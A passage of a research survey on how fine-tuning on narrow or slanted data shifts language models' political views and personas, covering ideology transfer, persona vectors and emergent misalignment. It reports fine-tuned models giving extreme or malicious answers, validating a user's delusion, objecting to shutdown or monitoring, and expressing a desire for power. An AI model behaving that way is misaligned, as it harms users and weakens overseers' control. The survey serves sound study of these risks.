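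The average also hides disagreement within a party. Atsizelti, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues (2025), in *De-Biasing Large Language Models*, warn that simulations of social groups can attribute the same decisions to all members and erase minority views, though they themselves propose fine-tuning on texts from inside the group. Losing minority views matters more as these models are put to more uses. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes using CommunityLM to map worldviews by state, city or congressional district. A district produces far fewer tweets than a national party, so a few prolific users could easily dominate its model.

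### From partisan text to moderation decisions

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) asked whether a political leaning learned from text would affect a task that doesn't call for an opinion. They assembled six collections of similar size, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and Reddit communities. They removed potentially hateful posts to isolate the effect of respectable partisan text. They then continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, on these collections.

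The models' political leanings were measured with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on a social and an economic axis, each running from −10 to 10. Training on partisan text generally moved the models in the expected direction. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the model towards the extremes.

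A later study, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), fine-tuned models on eight datasets, some political and some not, and found no significant difference between the two types on the same questionnaire. This is compatible with the result from Feng and colleagues, who compared text from opposite political sides. The later study compared political text with other text, so shifts to the left and to the right could have cancelled out.

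The more original part of Feng and colleagues' study came next. They took the original RoBERTa and the four versions with left-leaning or right-leaning training, and trained all five on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. The original training, the labelled examples and the settings were identical, so the partisan text was the only planned difference between the four. Overall accuracy on hate speech barely changed, but the versions differed in whom they protected:

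| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning versions did better on hate speech against minorities and that right-leaning versions tended to do better on hate speech against dominant groups. The figures support the first conclusion more firmly. Both left-leaning versions beat both right-leaning ones by between one and two points for Black and LGBTQ+ targets, but for men, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the lowest score of the four. Overall scores varied by several tenths of a point between repeated runs, and scores for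 individual groups probably vary more, so the smallest gaps in the table may be noise.

The models were less likely to flag misinformation from their own political side. Both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, and both right-leaning ones flagged it. The results were reversed for a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime. Someone running such a filter would see only a list of flagged articles, not the influence of earlier training on news. Here an assumption about whom to trust does seem to have survived further training on a different task, though the subject matter was still political.

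Combining the partisan versions raised the score on one of the hate-speech datasets to 90.2%, from 88.8% for the best single version. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the range of perspectives. But combining models often helps anyway, because their random errors partly cancel, so a fair comparison would also combine versions that share one leaning.

More recent projects have tried to instil an ideology deliberately. *PoliTune* (2024) uses a large model, Llama 3 70B, to synthesize training examples and preference pairs that express a chosen political position. The researchers had found unstructured text inefficient for this purpose. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, criticise the field's reliance on a simple division between left and right. Such work shows that developers can deliberately give a model a political position, which is different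 from a model acquiring one from a forum's ordinary posts.

### Models from different countries

Researchers have also studied this question for whole cultures, but with much weaker controls. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with a Chinese model on 200 prompts about individualism and deference to authority. One prompt asked whether an employee should put a promising personal project ahead of helping the team meet a deadline. They report individualism scores of 1.21 for GPT-4 and −0.89 for the Chinese model, and attribute the gap to the text each was trained on.

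The study's design can't support that attribution. The two products come from different companies, which trained them as assistants in different ways and under different laws, and any of these differences could produce the gap. The researchers also gave each model each prompt only once, at a setting that makes answers vary. Their abstract names Baidu's ERNIE Bot as the Chinese model, but their description of the method lists ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as examples of what they might have used, so the exact figures call for caution.

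PsyPost reports on a larger comparison, in which Tijl De Bie of Ghent University and his colleagues examined the ideological positions of 19 popular models. According to Discover Magazine, models from the West showed more support for ideas such as human rights and sustainability. This finding has the same weakness as the GPT-4 comparison. But the researchers also found that prompts in English drew more favourable descriptions of critics of the Chinese government, such as the publisher Jimmy Lai, than prompts in Chinese did. When the same model gives both answers, differences in maker or weights can't explain the gap. A likely explanation is that English and Chinese texts describe Lai differently and the model learned both descriptions, although developers may also have trained it to be more careful in one of the languages.

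### Neutral conversations rated in four countries

The communities discussed so far all wrote about politics, or at least about public life. Two researchers at Stanford tried a harder case, in which people from different countries rated answers in everyday conversations and a model trained on those ratings was then asked about world affairs. The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talk to chatbots and score the replies. PRISM labels each conversation by whether the participant was told to discuss values, a controversial subject, or neither. The researchers kept only the conversations labeled neither, and used raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico.

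For each country they collected about 600 pairs of replies in which one had scored at least two points higher than the other. They then used direct preference optimization to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to favour the replies that each country's raters had scored higher. Chatbots had written every reply, so the only trace of a rater's nationality was in which reply of each pair scored higher.

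The researchers tested the models on 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the proportions of people in each country who chose them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If opinions had carried over, the Chilean model should have matched Chileans better than the other models did.

Training a model on one country's ratings did not make it match that country's opinion better. All four models matched American and British opinion at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at between 0.70 and 0.72. The American and British models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than the other three, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs 0.033 and 0.016 worse, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. The same pattern would also be expected if the models had learned nothing about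 opinion from the ratings. Any model that resembles Americans and Britons more than Chileans and Mexicans will appear to match its own country better than the others if it is labeled American, and worse if it is labeled Chilean. Comparing different models on the same country's answers avoids this problem, and in that comparison the British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

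The ratings slightly affected style. In answers to 30 neutral prompts, the American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks. Only three of 22 style features differed reliably, all by small amounts. A classifier that used these features to distinguish the two models was right 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers stress that the model was very small, which limits the conclusion. Size alone doesn't stop a model from learning a community's attitudes, because GPT-2 models with about a quarter as many parameters learned them from partisan tweets, but those tweets stated the attitudes. To infer a view on religion or climate policy from preferences among chatbot replies, a model would need to have learned that the two go together in people, and half a billion parameters may be too few to learn such a weak association. The 600 rated pairs per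 country may also have been too few to reveal it.

A stronger test would be to train further copies on PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects, using the same number of pairs. If those copies also failed to move towards their own countries, the method was probably too weak to detect any transfer. If they did move, the null result for neutral conversations would be more convincing, at least for models of that size.

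## How far do the assumptions spread beyond the subject of the texts?

The PRISM ratings came from neutral conversations and carried hardly any opinion. Texts that lean one way on a single subject can have effects well beyond it. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 questions and answers about one subject, such as economics or music. They then asked it about policing, medicine, holidays and other subjects the training answers didn't cover.

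Language models wrote these answers for the experiment, and the researchers designed most of the sets to lean the same way throughout. Few journals are that uniform, so training on real papers might shift a model less.

The economics material consists of 200 questions, each with three answers, all in dry academic prose. One question asks what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital and profits distort investment, and that a narrow base with low rates is better. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital income and wealth because they are concentrated at the top. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness.

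For music, the researchers made two sets of questions and answers. One had 100 casual questions with answers from either a conservative country fan or a progressive fan of hip-hop and indie. The other had 150 questions about musical taste with answers from either a classical snob or a defender of pop. The researchers also made a set of 100 questions on food safety and three smaller sets resembling what a business might use: 62 questions on business and finance, 50 on human resources (HR), and 50 pieces of advice promoting food supplements.

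Keyword filters and manual review kept each set on its subject. Graham and colleagues say the data can pass moderation, the automatic screening of training files for harmful content. They don't describe a separate test of this, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted the files.

The slant is often easy to see. For example, the HR answer to a question about bringing all staff back to the office five days a week recommends caution because such rules are hardest on carers and disabled employees. The answers give no view on the other subjects.

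### How the researchers measured the spread

GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge, scoring the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p and a dimension k, such as social values, the shift is

Δ_k(p) = s̄_k(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄_k(p, starting model)

where s̄ is the mean score over repeated answers to the same prompt. A negative Δ is a move to the right. Averaging Δ over the prompts in a category gives the shift for that category.

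Breadth is the range of categories absent from the training data in which the average shift reliably differs from zero. The researchers tested ten categories of political and social questions and eight of everyday preferences. They added 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills as a negative control, since a political lean should make no difference to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

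Amplification is the shift produced by fine-tuning minus the shift produced by few-shot prompting. To measure the few-shot shift, the researchers gave the starting model five training examples in its prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random draws of examples.

The formula for Δ compares a model only with its own starting point, so it lacks the control needed to measure transfer as defined earlier. The balanced economics answers provide that control, because they share the other two versions' questions and academic prose.

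### From tax policy to criminal justice

Over subjects other than economics, the right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 by an average of −0.19 and the left-leaning answers moved it by +0.17. Since the middle of the scale is 0.5, a move of 0.19 covers more than a third of the distance from the centre to one end. The fuller results by category were as follows:

| Category | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
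|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Philosophy of education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
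| Moral foundations | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

All thirty shifts reliably differ from zero. Answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food also moved in the expected directions, while the negative control barely moved. On 25 economics questions kept out of the training data, the shifts were −0.23 and +0.26, so the model's answers moved almost as far on some unrelated subjects as on the one it was trained on. That comparison is rough, because answers can lean politically more on some subjects than on others.

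The balanced answers moved the model to the right in every category. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 already leaned slightly left. It scored 0.54 on the unused economics questions, and training on the balanced answers brought it to 0.50, the midpoint.

Whatever the cause, the control changes the apparent size of the effects. The columns average about −0.20 for the right-leaning answers, +0.19 for the left-leaning answers and −0.05 for the balanced version. Measured against the balanced version, the right-leaning answers shifted the average about 0.15 to the right, and the left-leaning answers shifted it just under 0.25 to the left.

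The business sets had effects nearly as large. The 50 HR answers moved the model by +0.15 on average. The finance answers moved it by −0.14 or +0.13, depending on their slant, although they were about topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts. A balanced finance set barely moved the model, so nearly all of the finance effect is transfer. The HR set had no balanced version to compare with, and a neutral HR manual might also have moved the model somewhat to the left.

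These shifts required very little text. Based on the training totals that Graham and colleagues report, an economics set had roughly 46,000 tokens and the country fan's answers had roughly 5,000, fewer than many journal articles. Training on those 5,000 tokens moved GPT-4.1 by about −0.22 across the same ten categories, slightly further than the right-leaning economics set did.

The spread from the music sets also had limits. The progressive fan's answers moved the model by about +0.15 on average in the political categories, but in five of the eight everyday categories the shift was indistinguishable from zero. The classical snob's answers moved the model in no consistent direction, shifting it to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) and to the left on the environment (+0.08).

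### Extreme answers to open questions

Average scores can hide occasional answers that would alarm the model's deployer. To look for these, Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. The judge marked 28% of the answers from the right-leaning economics model as extreme, compared with 0% for the starting model and the balanced version, 1% for the left-leaning version and 51% for the country fan.

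The 28% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 48%, because the rate differed so much between questions. The rate was 70% when the question was about Jewish people and 45% when it was about Black people, but zero for gay marriage and women in leadership. The 28% also depends on what counts as extreme. One answer the researchers list as extreme attributes differences between ethnic groups partly to heredity. Another says that low-skilled immigration lowers the wages of native workers, a position some mainstream economists hold. The researchers reviewed every flagged answer and largely agreed with the judge.

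The researchers also used 85 prompts about controversial right-wing views, many of which pushed the model towards an extreme reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning economics model and the balanced one both scored 0.28 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the starting model. In a later run, the right-leaning model scored 0.40, the balanced one 0.29 and the starting model 0.14. Some of the extremity on these prompts therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on academic economics of any slant. The open questions are better evidence of an acquired outlook, since the balanced model gave no extreme answers to them.

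### The effect of tone

The researchers also rewrote the economics answers in the friendlier style of ChatGPT, keeping the questions and the content. This reduced the average shift from about −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning answers and from +0.19 to +0.16 for the left-leaning ones. The rewrite had a much greater effect on the open questions, where extreme answers from the right-leaning model fell from 28% to 2%. An author's academic manner may therefore affect how extreme the results are almost as much as the argument does.

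The food-safety sets tested tone more directly. One gave accurate answers in plain scientific prose, and another gave accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of wholesome food and purity. The judge now scored answers from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). On health questions, where the starting model scored 0.10, training on the wellness set raised the score by 0.49 and training on the plain set lowered it by 0.06. The wellness set also raised scores by 0.55 on architecture and 0.37 on pet care.

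These figures probably overstate the change in what the model would accept as true. On the negative control, questions about hobbies and games, the wellness version rose by 0.27 and the plain version fell by 0.27. The resulting gap of 0.54 is almost the same as the 0.55 gap on health questions. A question about jigsaw puzzles leaves very little room for credulity about science, so the judge must have been responding largely to the prose style.

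A more informative test used 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up chemotherapy. The judge scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 to 1. The starting model scored 0.74, the plain version 0.82 and the wellness version 0.58. When a user said that a new 5G tower was causing intrusive thoughts, the wellness version replied with sympathy and called the wish for decisive action understandable.

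Even this result may not be due to the wellness tone. The model trained on right-leaning business answers scored lower still, at 0.51, and its training data had nothing to do with wellness. The two accurate food-safety sets also differ in content as well as tone. In one pair of sample answers, the plain version explains bacterial growth with the Arrhenius equation, while the wellness version recommends a fridge thermometer and a two-hour limit for food left out.

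### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

On the unused economics questions, few-shot prompting had almost the same effect as fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples in the prompt moved GPT-4.1 by −0.22, and fine-tuning moved it by −0.23. But across the ten other categories, the prompt moved it by only about −0.01 on average, compared with about −0.20 for fine-tuning. On criminal justice, the prompted model moved in the opposite direction, by +0.11.

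For left-leaning economics, prompting produced most of the spread that fine-tuning did. The average shift across the ten categories was +0.15 with prompting and just under +0.20 with fine-tuning, and three categories showed no reliable difference between the two. The claim that fine-tuning shifts a model much more than the same examples in a prompt is therefore only weakly supported here, though it is strongly supported for the other side of this experiment. With the wellness answers, prompting had little effect even on the subject of the training data, producing a shift of +0.05 compared with +0.47 from fine-tuning.

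The comparison also favors fine-tuning because the fine-tuned economics models went through 200 examples four times, while the prompted ones saw five examples. Amplification therefore reflects both the change in weights and the larger amount of text. Researchers could separate the two effects by prompting GPT-4.1 with all 200 examples, which would fit in its prompt. Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a cheap way to preview the effects of fine-tuning, but for right-leaning economics it would have missed most of the spread.

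### Checks without a judge, and on another model

Using GPT-4.1 to judge answers from versions of GPT-4.1 is an obvious weakness, as the wellness results show. The researchers therefore wrote 159 questions with two possible answers, one coded left and one coded right, and counted the letters the models chose. The right-leaning economics model chose the left-coded answer 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-leaning one 84%. These gaps are too large to come from the judge's bias toward certain prose styles. The right-leaning model is now further from the balanced one, which reverses the earlier asymmetry, so there is no good basis for saying which side's views transfer more strongly.

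A second check used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers matched those of Democrats and of Republicans, then subtracted the Republican figure from the Democratic one. The starting model scored +0.047, the right-leaning economics model +0.008 and the left-leaning one +0.072. The two fine-tuned models differed most on guns, where the right-leaning model scored −0.03 and the left-leaning one +0.21 on the 2020 questions. Their answers hardly differed on automation, trust in science or, more surprisingly, race. The right-leaning model often volunteered extreme views about ethnic groups, a change that someone using only the survey would have missed.

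The effects were weaker in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. By the judge's scores, right-leaning economics answers moved it by −0.04, left-leaning ones by +0.09 and the HR answers by +0.05. The balanced economics answers moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning ones did, so by this measure there was no rightward transfer. The result was clearer on the two-choice questions. Gemma picked left-coded answers 39% of the time before training, 21% after right-leaning economics, 32% after balanced economics and 46% after left-leaning economics.

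Graham and colleagues also mixed the economics answers with an equal number of generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The left-leaning shift fell by about half, to +0.10, and remained reliable in all ten categories. The right-leaning shift nearly vanished, averaging −0.02, and was reliable only for the environment and for science and technology. The researchers link the difference to GPT-4.1's original leftward lean, which the right-leaning answers have to overcome.

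The researchers also asked the models to choose physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. GPT-4.1 chose right over left 44.5% of the time before the economics training, 49% after training on right-leaning texts, and 36% after training on left-leaning ones. Choices between clockwise and counterclockwise, and between port and starboard, mostly shifted in the same way, but those between east and west did not. Economic views give no reason to prefer one physical direction over another, so this part of the effect probably comes from associations between words.

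### Openly partisan answers

Researchers had already seen political views spread from one subject to another. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 answers to questions on one of six topics, such as race, immigration or science. GPT-4 wrote the answers to express a left- or right-leaning view without naming it, and the researchers filtered out questions that touched on the other topics.

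After GPT-3.5 was trained on right-leaning answers about race, the share of its science answers that GPT-4 judged right-leaning rose from 5% to 41%, and the left-leaning share fell from 57% to 6%. To check that the models had not merely picked up partisan phrases, Chen and colleagues gave them the Political Compass questionnaire, and their results also moved in the intended directions.

The assumptions spread unevenly in the smaller model, Llama 2. Training it on 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its answers on immigration well to the left, but training it on 100 right-leaning answers about gender barely changed them. Training it on right-leaning answers about immigration even reduced the share of its answers on guns that leaned right, from 46% to 27%.

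Chen and colleagues found a substantial shift even when only about one in fifty training examples was partisan, which seems to conflict with the effect of dilution on GPT-4.1. But they used five times as many partisan examples and much older models. When generating responses, they also instructed the model to give an answer that reflected a distinct political ideology, so the scores measure which side a model took when pressed to take one. They may be a weaker guide to how the model would answer an ordinary user.

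### Sports teams

A narrow training set can also change a model's political answers without passing on any particular politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B to name a favourite sports team. One copy trained on 98 examples naming teams from coastal American states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the South. Each example contained only the question and a team's name.

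Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. There was some reason to expect this, since language models associate teams with politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's refusals were similar for self-declared conservatives and self-declared fans of the Dallas Cowboys, whose supporters are among the most conservative in American football.

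Both copies changed, but in similar ways. When asked to rate their support for nine political causes, parties and issues from 0 to 9, they gave far more varied answers than the original model, which had put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. Both also sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original model had almost always answered 9.

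The copies differ only in the region of the teams, so each is a control for the other. The transfer of regional politics was close to zero. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, or made them less coherent. When asked to explain its rating for abortion, the coastal copy once generated "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Graham and colleagues accurately cite the experiment as showing that training on sports preferences shifts political beliefs, but they omit that the shift did not follow the expected direction.

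### Consciousness and compassion

Assumptions can also spread outside party politics. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley, Marks and Evans fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious, mixed with an equal quantity of generic instructions. They then tested it for 20 attitudes, many about how people should treat AI systems. According to the figures Graham and colleagues reproduce, the model said it deserved moral consideration in 63% of trials, objected to having its persona changed in 54%, expressed a negative view of being shut down in 25%, and objected to people monitoring its reasoning in only 2%. These are rates after training, without the starting model's rates for comparison, so they don't show how much the training changed each attitude.

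Graham and colleagues compared this model with an unmodified GPT-4.1 that had ten of the consciousness claims in its prompt. The two had similar average rates across the 20 attitudes, 31.5% for fine-tuning and 27.4% for prompting, but differed widely on some of them. The prompted model expressed a desire for more power in 87% of trials, compared with 51% for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning produced more objections to training on false documents (55% against 20%). An instruction to pretend to be conscious gave a much higher average, 82.3%.

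The studies so far trained models mainly on questions and answers, but a scholar's papers are documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used about 2,700 model-written documents, including reports, policy memos and research abstracts. They treated animal welfare as something that competent institutions routinely consider, and were meant to avoid telling readers to care about animals. This makes them closer to texts with an unstated ethical assumption. The assumption was still partly explicit, because the template for the documents asserted that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities.

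The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and trained a control copy on documents about urban density produced by the same procedure. They chose urban density because it also has left-wing associations. They say the animal-welfare documents never mentioned humans. They presumably mean as objects of concern, since one sample names the scientists in charge of a study of hospitalised cats. The model trained on those documents still scored higher than the control on a test of compassion toward humans, both before (p = 0.007) and after (p = 0.009) further training on ordinary instructions. In one question, a user was tired of a homeless person asking for money outside the office, and an answer scored a point if it showed concern for the homeless person's situation.

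The test was small, however, with only about 15 questions, some of them on other matters, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not correct for the many comparisons they made. They also report that the models often answered in gibberish or in other languages. On separate benchmarks, the animal-welfare documents had no reliable effect on power-seeking, willingness to accept correction or resistance to attempts to bypass safety training.

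## Why do a few texts shift a model's views on unrelated subjects?

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the 200 right-leaning economics answers shifted its views on criminal justice more than on any other subject tested, even though none of the answers mention prisons. A common explanation is that the model had already learned to link the two subjects before fine-tuning. In the United States, people who want lower taxes on capital are also more likely to want tougher sentencing, and a model has to learn which opinions go together to predict their writing well. Graham and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models reproduced fine-grained correlations between people's demographic traits and their opinions. Fine-tuning on one opinion could then shift the others too.

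### Inferring the kind of author

Pretraining text comes from millions of authors, and the next words in a text depend partly on who is writing. Given the first half of an unsigned editorial, a base model can predict the second half better if its activations represent whether the writer is a libertarian or a socialist. According to the latent-author account, fine-tuning has a similar but lasting effect, raising the probability of the kind of author who would have written the training texts. That author's views on unrelated subjects, such as prisons, then also become more likely in the model's outputs.

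Bayes' rule shows how faint the slant of each text can be. Let A be a free-market conservative and B the moderate voice of the starting model. Then

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × rⁿ

where n is the number of training examples and r is how many times likelier each example is to come from A than from B. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose r is 1.05, so that nobody could identify the author from a single answer. Two hundred answers multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the odds of A began at 1 to 1,000, they end at about 17 to 1, a probability of roughly 95%. After only 100 answers they would have reached about 1 to 8.

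This calculation treats every answer as independent evidence, so it overstates the total when one model wrote all the answers following the same instructions. Fine-tuning also doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Graham and colleagues trained on the same 200 answers four times, and the repeats kept changing the weights even though they provided no new evidence about the author.

The account only partly fits the few-shot results. Five examples in a prompt would multiply the odds by just 1.28, which is consistent with how little the right-leaning examples spread to other subjects. But five left-leaning examples produced most of the spread that fine-tuning did. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1, which already leans slightly left, starts with higher odds of a left-leaning author and so needs fewer examples, but nobody has measured those odds.

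Mixing in generic answers raises a similar difficulty. An answer about programming that A and B are equally likely to give has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, yet adding an equal number of generic answers halved the left-leaning shift and nearly removed the right-leaning one. The account can explain this if generic answers are evidence for the ordinary assistant. If each were 1.05 times as likely to come from B as from A, 200 of them would exactly cancel the economics answers.

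### The persona selection model

Developers have already trained chatbots to answer as one kind of speaker. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the latent-author idea to these chatbots. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

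Researchers have tested this idea mostly on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues argue that people who plant security holes in other people's software are more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so the Assistant becomes more malicious too. The same reasoning applies to a model that, after training on archaic bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

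Some of the best evidence comes from changing the training prompts. When the user in those prompts explicitly asks for insecure code, training on essentially the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues reason that writing bad code on request implies obedience rather than malice. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to behave badly only when asked to, and the test questions contain no such request.

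The theory can fit many outcomes after the fact. It seemed to predict that Terry's two sports-team models would diverge politically, and they didn't. A defender could reply that a team's name is weak evidence of a person's politics. That may be right, but the theory gives no way to calculate in advance how much a given answer reveals about its author.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well machine-learning researchers could predict the effects of 64 datasets. The researchers identified a behaviour that the data caused in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. People should be fairly good at this task if a dataset's effect depends on what sort of person would have written it. The low human score is partly due to the choice of datasets, since Ye and colleagues had searched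 for data whose effects were hard to foresee. It still suggests that people often wouldn't notice the relevant properties of a text.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that personas explain everything an assistant does. In an online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader singled out the question of whether models will remain persona-like as reinforcement learning makes up more of their training.

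### Persona vectors

If fine-tuning selects among existing personas, some measurable quantity inside the model should change when it does. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one in *Persona Vectors* (2025). At each layer, a model's activation for a token is a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers average these lists over responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and over responses that don't, then subtract:

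v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Suppose each average had three numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for flattering responses and (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) for candid ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the persona vector, (0.8, 0, 0.1). Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, cancels out.

The vector can also change the model's behaviour. While the model generates text, researchers replace its activation h with

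h′ = h + αv

A positive α adds the trait and a negative one removes it. According to Marks and colleagues, adding vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up produced the matching behaviour in each case. Training data, instructions and examples in the prompt also moved activations along these vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning works much like a very long prompt.

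Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, applied the same subtraction to moral concerns in 14 models. To get a vector for care, for example, they averaged activations over short scenarios about harm and subtracted the average over scenarios about other concerns, such as loyalty or authority. The vectors helped to separate Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and adding a vector shifted the models' moral answers in a predictable direction. They found that this structure emerges during pretraining and that later training changes parts of it. A model therefore has something like an internal scale for moral outlook before anyone fine-tunes it on a journal of ethics.

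A persona vector is weaker evidence for personas than its name suggests. The subtraction that produces it picks up any consistent difference between the two sets of responses, including word choice and length. If adding a vector makes a model flatter people, then the vector can cause flattery, but fine-tuning may have caused it in a different way. For the economics answers, nobody seems to have used persona vectors to test whether a single inferred identity explains the spread. Graham and colleagues leave that test to future work.

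### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to them. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, it answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

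The team used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This second network expresses each activation as a combination of a few "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, the team took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations to see which caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

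The most powerful of the ten features, which the team named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice. This fits the latent-author account, since someone who gives absurd advice about brakes may well be joking. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers, and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. That comparison used only one training run per dataset.

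In another experiment, the team trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, by rewarding it for wrong answers rather than giving it sample answers to imitate. It still became misaligned on unrelated questions, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Since a reward carries far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something already in the model.

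Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four smaller open models. They picked about 30 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of what each responds to, and 20% of these caused misalignment when added. Adding one such feature to Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most almost never had this effect, so disturbing the model's activations is not enough to explain the result. However, the features that fine-tuning had changed more did not tend to cause more misalignment when added. One would expect some relation if these features were the main route from training to behaviour.

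Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. Such a fast reversal fits the idea that the model switches back to an existing persona. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recovery at first, but traces it largely to a difference in response length between the datasets. With the lengths matched, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The paper also reports only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

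### Documents and answers

These experiments used answers written by language models. Vetter and colleagues tested whether documents written by people have the same effect. They took a sample of one million web pages and selected those that most strongly activated the misalignment features. Many of the selected pages were about villains, domination and manipulation. They generated a suitable question for each page, cleaned up the text, and fine-tuned models on the result.

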